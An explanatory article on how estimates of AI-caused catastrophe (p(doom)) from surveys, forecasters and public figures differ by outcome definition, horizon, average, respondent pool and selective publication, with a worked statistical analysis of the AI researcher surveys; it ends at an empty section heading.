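# Comparing estimates of AI catastrophe across years

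## What the estimates are and why their changes are hard to read

A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People informally call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Since 2008, such estimates have appeared in conference polls, surveys of researchers, forecasting projects, books and interviews. They are degrees of belief, because no AI catastrophe has happened and so nobody can calculate a frequency from past cases. A figure of 10% means only that the event seems that likely to the person who gives it.

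People nevertheless compare the figures and look for a trend. A casual collection might start with *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which reports a poll of participants at an Oxford conference. It could also include two surveys of AI researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), along with two polls of people who work on AI safety, from 2021 and 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord gave another figure in his 2020 book *The Precipice* and repeated it in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. All the figures except Ord's are medians, meaning the middle answer.

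| Source | Figure | Outcome | Horizon | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 5% | Human extinction through superintelligent AI | Before 2100 | Participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks |
| AI researchers, 2016 | 5% | "Extremely bad" effect (e.g. human extinction) of machines that outdo humans at every task, assuming such machines exist | None ("the long run") | Authors at two machine-learning conferences |
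| Toby Ord, 2020 | About 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Next 100 years | One philosopher |
| Safety researchers, 2021 | 20% or 30% | A future drastically less valuable than it could have been, through too little technical safety research (20%) or through AI systems not doing what their deployers intended (30%) | None | 44 people working on long-term AI risk |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% or 10% | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, from AI advances (5%) or from human inability to control AI (10%) | None, or 100 years in one version (5%) | Authors at six AI publication venues |
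| Safety leaders, 2026 | 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk |

Someone who looks only at the figures sees worry creep up from 2008 to 2021, collapse in 2023 and recover by 2026. The other columns spoil the story. Between 2021 and 2023 the respondents switch from people whose job is AI safety to authors of AI papers in general. The organisers of the 2026 poll did not restrict the cause to AI, so an attendee who feared nuclear war could count that too. Even the two rows for AI researchers, which come from the same series of surveys, rest on different questions. (The 2016 question was still in the survey in 2023, and its median was again 5%.)

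### Existential catastrophe, and Ord's one in ten

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Disempowerment is a lasting loss of humanity's control over its future, with or without deaths. Sources differ on which of these outcomes they count. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI, although the mathematician Timothy Gowers would normally use it for existential risk in general. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines p(doom) just as narrowly. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) points out that some people who quote a p(doom) also include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

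Ord uses the broad definition. He put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (broadly, AI that does not pursue what humans value) at 1 in 10 over the next 100 years, against 1 in 30 for pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He rounded these numbers, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and warned in the book that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%, which includes every other figure in the table. It is also not quite clear which routes to disaster the 10% covers. Ord's chapter concentrates on an AI system that seizes control, but it also mentions a gradual handover of power and deliberate misuse, and the book has no separate figure for either.

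In the 2024 talk, Ord said that none of his estimates had changed much. For AI, he described developments that pushed the risk in both directions. Language models had replaced game-playing agents as the most advanced systems, which had mixed effects on the risk. Companies were racing harder, which raised it, and governments had begun to take it seriously, which lowered it. An estimate can therefore stay about the same even when its author has learned new things that bear on it.

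Ord's remarks on climate change distinguish reducing a risk from learning that it was lower all along. Cutting emissions does the first, whereas better knowledge of how strongly the climate responds to carbon only does the second. An estimate of AI risk could fall for either reason, and readers couldn't tell which from the number alone.

### Where the figures come from

Repeated surveys provide the best data for measuring a trend. The main one is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran among published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers keep nearly all the questions identical from year to year. They write to every author they can reach from a set of leading publication venues, two at first and six from 2023, and randomly assign different versions of some questions. Several questions concern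 high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

One-off surveys are more numerous but harder to use. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, who gave about a one in three chance that superintelligent AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Because "bad" includes many outcomes short of extinction, placing this 33% in the table between the 2008 and 2016 figures would make expert concern appear to rise sharply and then fall. When Grace and colleagues separated the two answers in 2016, the medians were 10% for "bad" and 5% for "extremely bad".

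Forecasting tournaments and panels recruit people specifically to give probabilities. They often include superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. Superforecasters tend to give low probabilities of AI catastrophe. In a 2022 tournament, their median probability of extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts, according to the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

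The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public in successive waves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the wave of May and June 2026, in which the organisers asked about yet another outcome, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They asked about 2030, 2050 and 2100, under both slow and rapid AI progress. For 2100, the median expert answered 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. A table that omits the scenario could list either number as "experts, 2026".

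On prediction platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can post a probability and revise it later, and the site publishes a running aggregate. The aggregate can change because regular users changed their minds or because new users arrived. A newer kind of estimate comes from AI systems instead of people. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes one example, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which puts the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

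Individual statements attract the most attention and come with the fewest details. During the public alarm of September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* put computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of human extinction next to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

### Five invented answers

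Suppose five researchers give catastrophe estimates of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 5%, and the mean is the sum divided by five, 15.6%. If the highest estimate rises from 60% to 90%, the mean rises to 21.6% and the median stays at 5%. If instead the middle estimate rises from 5% to 9%, the median nearly doubles and the mean rises only to 16.4%. Lopsided answers are common in the real surveys (the 2026 safety leaders had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%), so comparing one year's mean with another year's median can show a trend even when the answers are identical.

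Suppose the organisers repeat the survey a year later. In a panel, they ask the same five people again, so any difference between the two rounds comes from those people changing their answers. In a repeated cross-section, they put the same question to a fresh sample. Suppose the second sample leaves out the person who answered 1% and includes a newcomer who answers 30%. The answers are now 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%, with a median of 10% and a mean of 21.4%. Both averages rose, even though the four people who took part twice gave the same answers as before.

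In a repeated cross-section such as ESPAI, which surveys a new sample each time, the average can change because different people are in the group, even if nobody has changed their mind. This is called a composition effect. Large random samples make it less likely to happen by chance, but they do not help when the organisers start drawing from a different group. Panels such as LEAP survey the same people repeatedly, but members drop out, and those who stay may not think like those who leave.

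### What can move a series when nobody changes their mind

- The outcome definition is the exact event to which a probability refers. The chance that a car journey "goes wrong" is far higher if a flat tyre counts than if only a fatal crash does.
- The horizon is the period an estimate covers: up to a fixed date, a rolling number of years, or all future time. A boiler with a 2% chance of failing in any given year has about an 18% chance of failing within ten. (The 2% is a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens given that it has not happened yet.) Fixed dates also creep closer. "Before 2100" left about 92 years in 2008 and leaves about 74 in 2026.
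- A conditional estimate assumes that something else happens first. A goalkeeper may save one penalty in five, but the chance of seeing a save on Saturday is lower, because many matches have no penalty at all. The 2016 row in the table assumes that HLMI will exist.
- Wording can produce a framing effect, a difference in answers that comes from how somebody puts a question and not from what the question asks. An operation that 90% of patients survive sounds better than one that kills 10%.
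- The choice of average matters whenever a few answers are extreme. One billionaire on a street makes its mean income enormous and leaves the median ordinary.
- The respondent pool is the group from which the people giving estimates come. Poll dentists about sugar one year and confectioners the next, and opinion will appear to soften. Within a pool there is also non-response bias, a distortion that arises when those who answer differ in opinion from those who do not; restaurant comment cards come mostly from the delighted and the furious. Sandberg and Bostrom saw a related problem in their own poll: they left out blank answers, though some of the blanks may have meant zero.
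- Selective publication is the tendency for some estimates to become public more often than others, depending on their size, their author or the moment. Anglers talk about the big fish.

Several of these can operate at once and cancel out, so a flat series deserves as much suspicion as a rising one. A paraphrase can also introduce them. Shendruk quotes an AI researcher who puts the risk of extinction above 10% "within the next decade", and shortly afterwards restates the claim as "by 2030". Counting from September 2026, that shortens the period from ten years to roughly four. At a steady hazard rate, a 10% risk works out to about 1% a year over ten years and about 2.6% a year over four.

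### Why people want the trend

Ord said in his talk that the question he gets most often is how the risks have changed. The question is appealing because if the people who know AI best grow more worried as they learn more, everyone else has reason to worry too, and governments have reason to act. A higher average is not such a reason if it rose only because somebody polled a more worried group.

People sometimes see a trend in spoken estimates that are too loose to establish one. In December 2024 a BBC radio host asked Hinton whether he still saw a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. "Not really, 10 to 20," he replied when the host asked if the estimate had changed, and he conceded "if anything" when the host remarked that the figure had gone up. One account ran under the headline *‘Godfather of AI’ Revises His Odds of AI Destroying Humanity* (2024), and Common Dreams' *'Godfather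 of AI' Demands Strict Regulations* reported that he believed the chances were growing. The top of his range had doubled, so both reports had some basis. But Hinton's first answer was that not much had changed, and *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations, gives his personal estimate in the same year as "more than 50 percent".

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development, and takes this as a sign that unease is "no longer confined" to a small group of safety campaigners. Showing such a change requires an earlier measurement for comparison. In 2016, 48% of the researchers who answered a survey by Grace and colleagues already wanted society to give more priority to research on AI's risks. That was a different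 question, so the result cannot show whether unease has spread since, but it does make it hard to believe that unease was confined to campaigners in the recent past.

Harford doubts that exchanging such numbers is useful at all. He draws on the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who dealt with vague forecasts by tying each one to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting for the result. Waiting is little help when the forecast is that everyone will die. This is a serious objection to treating the figures as forecasts, but a weaker objection to using them as a record of opinion, because whether experts have become more worried is a factual question even if their worries are poorly calibrated. Even then, each figure needs a definite outcome and deadline, as Tetlock required, or comparing the figures cannot show whether opinion has changed.

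The compiler should first collect the estimates with their exact wording and ask which ones were never made public or lost something in the retelling. The comparison should then start from a question that organisers have repeated in the same words, since it needs the least adjustment. Other estimates can be added once the compiler has adjusted for the outcome definition, then for horizon and condition, and then for wording, answer format and choice of average. The compiler should consider who answered only after these steps, because if a different definition already explains a gap, there is no need to explain it by differences between respondents. Any remaining difference may come from a change in who responded or from people changing their minds, and the most direct way to tell is to look at forecasters who have answered the same question more than once.

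## Collecting the estimates: selective publication and misreporting

A compiler who copies only the percentage loses most of the information needed for later comparison. Nine details are worth recording for every estimate, preferably before many articles have quoted it. The table lists them for one of the most repeated estimates of 2026, a post on X by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend).

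| Field | What to record | Hubinger's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | The sentence or survey question itself | "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" |
| Outcome | The event the number refers to | AI kills all humans |
| Horizon | Start and end of the period | Ten years from September 2026 |
| Condition | Anything the person assumes first | None stated |
| Date given | When the person gave the figure, not when somebody reported it | 8 or 9 September 2026 |
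| Pool | Who could have answered | One person |
| Number invited and replying | Both counts | Does not apply |
| Type of average | Median, mean or other | None; the figure is a lower limit |
| Primary source | The post, transcript or paper itself | Hubinger's post |

Wrong dates can badly distort a trend. Wikipedia's list of p(doom) values dates the 5–50% estimate of Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to May 2025. Legg gave that answer in an online Q&A in May 2011, and the 2025 date is when an editor retrieved the page. Plotting the list by year therefore places a 2011 opinion among the reactions to modern language models. The same list dates Ord's one-in-ten estimate to 2023, three years after his book was published.

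Collections of estimates can just as easily omit the conditions attached to them. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a table of individual estimates, lists three 2019 figures from the safety researcher Adam Gleave for the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm: 60–70% if the AI safety community does nothing, 30–40% with a middling effort and 10–20% with the best effort. A list that gave only one number per person could make Gleave look very worried or fairly relaxed, depending on which figure it used.

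Survey estimates must be recorded with the exact question wording and the type of average. The mean answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers is reported as both 16.2% and 14.4%, and both are correct because they come from different versions of the question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives 16.2%, the mean for the 1,321 researchers who answered a version with no deadline. The 14.4% figure is the mean for a version about the next 100 years.

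### How figures change in transmission

The median in that survey was 5%, so half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or higher. One reporter wrote that 5% of researchers saw a high chance of extinction, mistaking a probability for a share of people. That claim happens to be roughly true if "high" means 70% or more. According to Kauk, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so about one researcher in twenty answered 70% or more. A reader who checked the claim against the data might therefore conclude that the reporter had understood the median.

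Shendruk's change from "within the next decade" to "by 2030" probably has an earlier source too. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Hubinger backed him and gave one, but for a different period. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported the two men's statements separately. So did Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, at least in the headline, which has Coxon's deadline and no percentage. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and name in one headline, although the summary beneath it attributes each part correctly. Shendruk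 wrote six days later and may have picked up the 2030 date from earlier coverage.

Reports more often lose smaller details. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) drops "more than" from Hubinger's estimate. Its summary also replaces the decade with "in the future" and adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in the sentence where Hubinger gives the estimate. Hubinger may have added that condition elsewhere, in which case the conditional estimate needs its own row.

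*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as saying that most people could die. In the original, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), the sentence begins with "If that happens", referring to a permanent loss of control over superintelligence. Christiano expects such a loss if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment.

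Some listed estimates were not originally given as estimates. Wikipedia's list has 10–90% for Jan Leike of Anthropic. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* shows that an interviewer offered this range as his own, and Leike replied that he would probably give the same one. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the funder Open Philanthropy, has an identical entry. In 2022 he wrote that, assuming transformative AI arrives very soon, he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. He was criticising overconfidence, but the list presents those limits as his p(doom). The entry for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, under 0.01%, is based on a remark that doom is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out.

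### Hinton's and Christiano's many numbers

Published lists give different figures for Geoffrey Hinton, mostly because he has given different figures himself. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two of his statements. In one, Hinton says that if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years at 10%. In the other, from a Q&A in April 2024, he says "I actually think the risk is more than 50%". Wikipedia's entry lists 10–20% as his "all-things-considered" estimate and more than 50% as his "independent impression". An independent impression is what someone concludes from their own reasoning, while an all-things-considered estimate also gives weight to the views of people who disagree, so one person can hold both at the same time.

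JLW Newsletter (2026) treated the two estimates as successive and found the "shift from 50% to 15%" telling. The numbers can be explained without a shift. Wikipedia dates both to 27 June 2024, which is also the date of an online recording, apparently of the session that Bensinger and colleagues place in April.

*List of p(doom) values*, maintained by PauseAI, a group campaigning for a halt to AI development, notes that Hinton "recently" said "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity and had earlier mentioned 10%. In one older version of the page, his figure covered 30 years without regulation, and in another it covered 20 years. In August 2026 he again said 10–20%, this time on CNN, and according to Axios he added that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

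Christiano's numbers are further apart. AI Impacts lists him at 10%, from a 2019 conversation about how much worse failures to align AI make the future in expectation. Wikipedia gives about 50%, dated 3 May 2023, when a newspaper published the figure. His post of 27 April 2023 gave probabilities for several outcomes within ten years of powerful AI, from 20% for the death of most humans to 46% for an irreversibly ruined future. He warned in the post that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having seen new evidence. AI Impacts still marked the 2019 figure as his most recent when the page was last edited, in December 2023.

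In a September 2026 footnote, Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these numbers as subjective beliefs not based on a model. Ten weeks later, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. This later estimate is a forecast of AI capabilities, so a compiler who records it as a catastrophe estimate will wrongly show Christiano's one-year risk rising from 4% to 33%.

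### Who publishes an estimate

Careful transcription cannot correct for estimates that were never made public. High estimates are more likely to become public, because someone who expects disaster has a reason to write about it and a journalist has a reason to report it, whereas an estimate of 2% is less newsworthy. By late 2026, eight of the 39 people on Wikipedia's list (about a fifth) had figures entirely above 70%, compared with at most about a twentieth of the researchers in the 2023 survey. Selective publication would produce a gap in this direction, but it may not explain all of it, because the list also includes journalists and executives and its entries answer many different questions.

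Low estimates can also be missing because the people who would give them reject the question. The builder of a search tool for 392 podcast episodes, largely from shows about AI safety, found estimates from 10% to 99%. A commenter pointed out the selection bias, and the builder agreed that sceptics seldom appear on such shows and that those who do tend to dispute the premise without giving a number.

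A famous person's estimate is more likely to be collected, whatever its size. Wikipedia's list includes a live streamer and a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, but a little-known specialist with a careful estimate of 5% would probably never make it. Famous people's estimates are also repeated more often. Reporters ask Hinton for his again and again, for example. Events such as a book launch or a widely discussed resignation also draw attention to an estimate.

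To see how large the effect can be, suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 900 put the probability of catastrophe at 5% and 100 put it at 40%. The mean across the whole field is (900 × 5% + 100 × 40%) / 1,000 = 8.5%. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second publish their estimates, there are nine published estimates of 5% and twenty of 40%, with a mean of about 29%. If nobody changes their estimate but 5% of the first group later publish instead of 1%, the published mean falls to about 16%.

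| Who publishes | Estimates of 5% | Estimates of 40% | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 900 | 100 | 8.5% | 5% |
| 1% of the unworried, 20% of the worried | 9 | 20 | 29% | 40% |
| 5% of the unworried, 20% of the worried | 45 | 20 | 16% | 5% |
| 1% of the unworried, 60% of the worried | 9 | 60 | 35% | 40% |

The median is also distorted, dropping from 40% to 5% when 36 more unworried people publish their estimates. Only the ratio between the two groups' publication rates affects the averages, so even a tiny published sample would be right on average if both groups were equally likely to publish. The last row crudely represents a public alarm, in which worried people who had kept quiet decide to publish.

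### The statements of September 2026

Such an alarm followed Coxon's resignation. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Hubinger replied within about a day. He was responding to a colleague's very public departure, so his reply was unprompted, as Stanciuc calls it, only in the sense that no interviewer had asked for it.

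Christiano published his statement on 9 September. On 29 September The Jerusalem Post published *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story about video testimonials by current and former AI company employees. In one, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at no less than 10% and called that "ridiculously high".

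To tell whether these people became more worried or only said in public what they had long thought, we need an earlier figure from each of them. Coxon's widely quoted sentences contain no probability. Neither Hubinger nor Nanda appears in the AI Impacts table, which covers people working on AI safety up to 2023, and Wikipedia has only the September post for Hubinger and nothing for Nanda. Either of them may have given a number in an interview that the people compiling these lists didn't notice. Until somebody finds one, their statements are a first measurement and cannot show a change in either direction.

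Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone, which seems to confirm an existing view. Axios notes that Hinton, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei had expressed similar views for years. Some observers thought Hubinger's post was fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market launch, and others thought it was a blunder. Either theory would explain why the number came out in September, but wouldn't show how long he had held it.

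The videos have a selection effect. Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, collected them to let people worried about AI address the public directly, so an employee who puts the risk at 0.5% had no reason to take part. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, gave Reuters a reason for disclosure: "It's on me and the rest of the field to be direct". But he also made a claim about the risk itself, which he said was "ramping up pretty fast".

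Christiano is the clearest exception. He had published estimates before, and he writes in his statement that he "now" believes there is a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He attributes this to the recent trajectory of AI capabilities and the continuing difficulty of alignment. His view has changed, by his own account, at least about how soon things could go wrong, although his new percentages can't be compared directly with the old ones.

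A few people also responded to the alarm with low estimates. The founder of the website 15.ai, known as 15, posted a figure under 1% on 9 September and said it had not changed much. The post attracted far less attention than Hubinger's. On this record, the wave mainly shows people disclosing their estimates, with one documented change of mind. It is unclear whether Hubinger and Nanda were less worried in 2023.

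### Lists and databases

Most entries in Wikipedia's list have a date, and footnotes often explain what the number refers to, but the list has no visible rule for who belongs on it. A copy from August 2025 on the site Sizzltek includes the forecaster Eli Lifland and two others whom editors have since removed. Musk's range is 10–30% in that copy and 10–20% in the later version, and a reader who sees only the two tables cannot tell whether he changed his mind or an editor chose a different source. A difference between the whole list's averages at two dates would mostly reflect editing.

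PauseAI links each percentage in its list to a source and acknowledges that definitions differ and that time horizons are often missing. The list mixes individuals' estimates with survey results, and includes the odds for Russian roulette and shark attacks for scale. It often uses means for the survey groups, although a note gives the 2023 medians of 5–10%. The list is fairly candid for campaign material, but using it to measure a trend would require examining each row separately.

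The AI Impacts list comes closest to the recording sheet. Its 25 rows have a column for what exactly the person estimated and another that separates latest best guesses from older or conditional figures. The page is labeled an early, very incomplete draft, and it stops in 2023. Combining it with a newer list is risky. AI Impacts lists the computer scientist Scott Aaronson at 2% in 2023 for the generative AI race playing a central causal role in human extinction. Wikipedia lists him at 5–50% in October 2026, "depending on the definition of doom" and counting all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. Aaronson may have become more worried, but the two entries can't establish that because they cover different outcomes.

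Much of that table comes from an older project, which Michael Aird announced on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2020 in *Database of existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020). Aird wanted a shared collection that anyone could extend, and he asked readers to flag estimates he had misinterpreted. One entry has a note, preserved in a later copy, that a secondary source seems to treat the figure as an estimate of extinction risk, although the quotation suggests "global catastrophic risk". Aird also put a blank spreadsheet ahead of the database so that people could write down their own estimates before seeing anyone else's.

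That precaution matters because estimates influence one another. List-makers copy from earlier lists, journalists copy from the lists, and experts read both. Ten articles that quote Hinton's 10–20% contain only one estimate, which he says already takes other people's opinions into account. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, a 2020 review, finds that researchers on existential risk often keep citing poorly made estimates when more rigorous ones exist.

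In an extreme case, in November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. In their explanations, 18% of which referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, Kauk finds evidence that the models are probably repeating what humans have written. Adding their 241 answers to a database would mostly count the same human opinions again.

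### What a compiler can do about selection

The easiest remedy is a fixed inclusion rule, written before the compiler looks at any numbers. The rule might include every first-person numerical estimate by an author at certain conferences, limited to one per person per year, with refusals entered as blanks. This prevents arbitrary changes in who is listed and makes the compiler treat cases like Leike's consistently. It can't supply estimates that people never publish. In the invented field, even a perfect rule would find only the 29 published estimates, which have a mean of 29%.

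Surveys that invite a whole population do better, because the invitation does not depend on what anyone believes. ESPAI comes close to this, though non-response can still bias its results. If 15% of the unworried researchers in the invented field answered and 30% of the worried ones did, the mean would be about 11%, which is too high but much closer to 8.5% than to 29%. The 2020 review recommends structured elicitation such as the Delphi technique, in which selected experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The compiler should keep the first-round answers as the record of independent opinion.

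Weighting can be used to correct a skewed sample after it is collected. If the compiler knew that 1% of the unworried and 20% of the worried had published, each estimate of 5% could count for 100 people and each estimate of 40% for five. The nine low estimates would then represent 900 people and the twenty high ones 100, giving a mean of 8.5%. In practice, nobody knows these rates. Guessing 3% for the unworried group instead of the true 1% gives a mean of about 14%. Surveys usually weight by observable traits, such as seniority or country, which works only if the people in each category who didn't answer hold similar views to those who did.

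The compiler can calculate bounds on the mean without guessing what the people who stayed silent would have said. The lower bound assumes they would all have said 0%, and the upper bound assumes they would all have said 100%. With public estimates from 29 of 1,000 people, the true mean could be between 0.8% and 98%. If 600 of the 1,000 had answered a survey with a mean of 8.5%, the range would be 5.1% to 45.1%. The width of the range in percentage points always equals the percentage of people who did not answer. To narrow it, the compiler has to get more answers or assume something about the people who gave none.

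## Starting from a repeated question: the surveys of AI researchers

When organisers ask researchers the same question twice in the same words, a difference between the results cannot come from a change in the outcome, horizon, condition or answer format. Either the second group consists of different people, or opinion has moved, or the difference is due to chance, and a compiler can at least estimate how much of it chance might explain. The compiler also has fewer adjustments to make, and so fewer opportunities to introduce error.

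Repeating a question also removes most of the harm from a steady bias. If a slightly leading question adds three points to everybody's answer, it misleads people who want to know how worried researchers are, but the three points cancel when the compiler subtracts one year's average from another's. The same is true if worried people are more likely to answer the survey, provided that tendency is equally strong each time. When measuring a trend, the compiler should therefore look hardest at what changed between rounds and can worry less about flaws that were always there.

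Respondents can still interpret the same words differently once the world has changed. People who answered a question about "future AI advances" in the summer of 2022 had never used ChatGPT, which came out that November. Organisers may also want to update a question, and the safe way is to run both versions side by side. In 2023 the organisers of ESPAI wanted to add work on bias in AI models to the examples in a question about safety research, so they randomly gave half of the respondents the old list and half the new one. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the answers (p = 0.56), which let them pool the results and continue the series.

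### Whom the organisers asked, and what

In 2016 ESPAI's organisers wrote to authors at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 they wrote to a random half of the people who had published there the year before, because another survey was using the other half. In 2023 they added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and wrote to all the authors, at 18,459 working addresses.

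The emails gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In a 2023 pilot, the organisers offered one group of researchers $50 and another group nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered everyone $50 for what they estimated was about 16 minutes' work.

Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire, chosen at random, so the group that saw each part is a fair sample of everyone who took the survey. Since not everyone saw every question, a survey with 738 respondents can contain a question that only 149 people answered. Critics have sometimes wrongly assumed that most respondents skipped such questions.

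The catastrophe estimates come from two kinds of question. The general one dates from 2016, and in the later surveys every respondent received it. Respondents assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and divide 100% probability among five outcomes for its overall impact on humanity "in the long run". The two extremes are "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, and "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Between them are "on balance good", a neutral option and "on balance bad".

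In 2022 the organisers added a direct question that makes no assumption about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In one version, respondents estimated how likely "future AI advances" were to cause either human extinction or a disempowerment of humanity that would be about as severe and lasting. A second version kept the outcome but changed the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third, new in 2023, added a deadline to the first, "within the next 100 years". No respondent saw more than one version.

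| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 3 May to 28 June | 12 June to 3 August | 5 to 24 October |
| Publication venues | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | Somewhat higher than in 2023 | 17% | 15% |
| General question: median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| General question: median for "extremely good" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Direct question: median, from AI advances | Not asked | 5% | 5% |
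| Direct question: median, from inability to control AI | Not asked | 10% | 10% |
| Direct question: median, from AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% |

The question about loss of control covers only one of the ways AI advances could lead to disaster, so it should get lower estimates than the question about AI advances in general, but it got higher ones. In 2023 the mean was 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for AI advances, and given the random assignment and sample sizes, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing the 2022 mean for AI advances (15.7%) with the 2023 mean for loss of control would make concern appear to have risen by almost a quarter in a year, mostly because the question changed.

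### One average fell and the other did not

The median estimates of catastrophe did not change between 2016 and 2023, but the means moved in different directions depending on the question. From 2022 to 2023, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. On the direct question about AI advances, the mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. Researchers can therefore appear to have become less worried or more worried, depending on which result is quoted.

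The rise is easy to dispose of. In 2022 there were 149 replies with a standard deviation of 22.1 points, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean. In 2023 there were 1,321 replies with a standard deviation of 23. The standard error of the change, roughly the amount by which luck in sampling would typically shift it, is

√(22.1² / 149 + 23² / 1,321) = √(3.28 + 0.40) ≈ 1.92 points.

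A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed change of 0.5 points, so it runs from about −3.3 to +4.3. The data are consistent with a modest fall, no change or a modest rise. Nearly nine tenths of the uncertainty comes from the small 2022 sample, so even an infinitely large survey in 2023 would hardly have narrowed the interval.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | Change in points | 95% interval |
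|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, AI advances: mean | 15.7% (149 replies) | 16.2% (1,321) | +0.5 | −3.3 to +4.3 |
| Direct question, inability to control AI: mean | 20.5% (162) | 19.4% (661) | −1.1 | −5.6 to +3.4 |
| General question: share giving "extremely bad" at least 10% | 48% (559) | 38% (2,704) | −10 | −14.5 to −5.5 |

Pooling the two direct versions, with more weight for the more precise one, gives a change of about −0.2 points, with an interval from −3.0 to +2.7. The direct questions therefore provide evidence against a fall as large as the five points on the general question.

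Sampling error doesn't explain the five-point fall in answers to the general question in 2023 either. The exact interval for the fall depends on the spread of the answers, but that spread has a limit. With a mean of 14%, the standard deviation can be at most about 35 points, which happens if 14% of people answer 100% and everyone else answers 0%. Even if answers were split this implausibly in both years, the interval would run from about 2 to 8 points.

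### Why two similar questions moved differently

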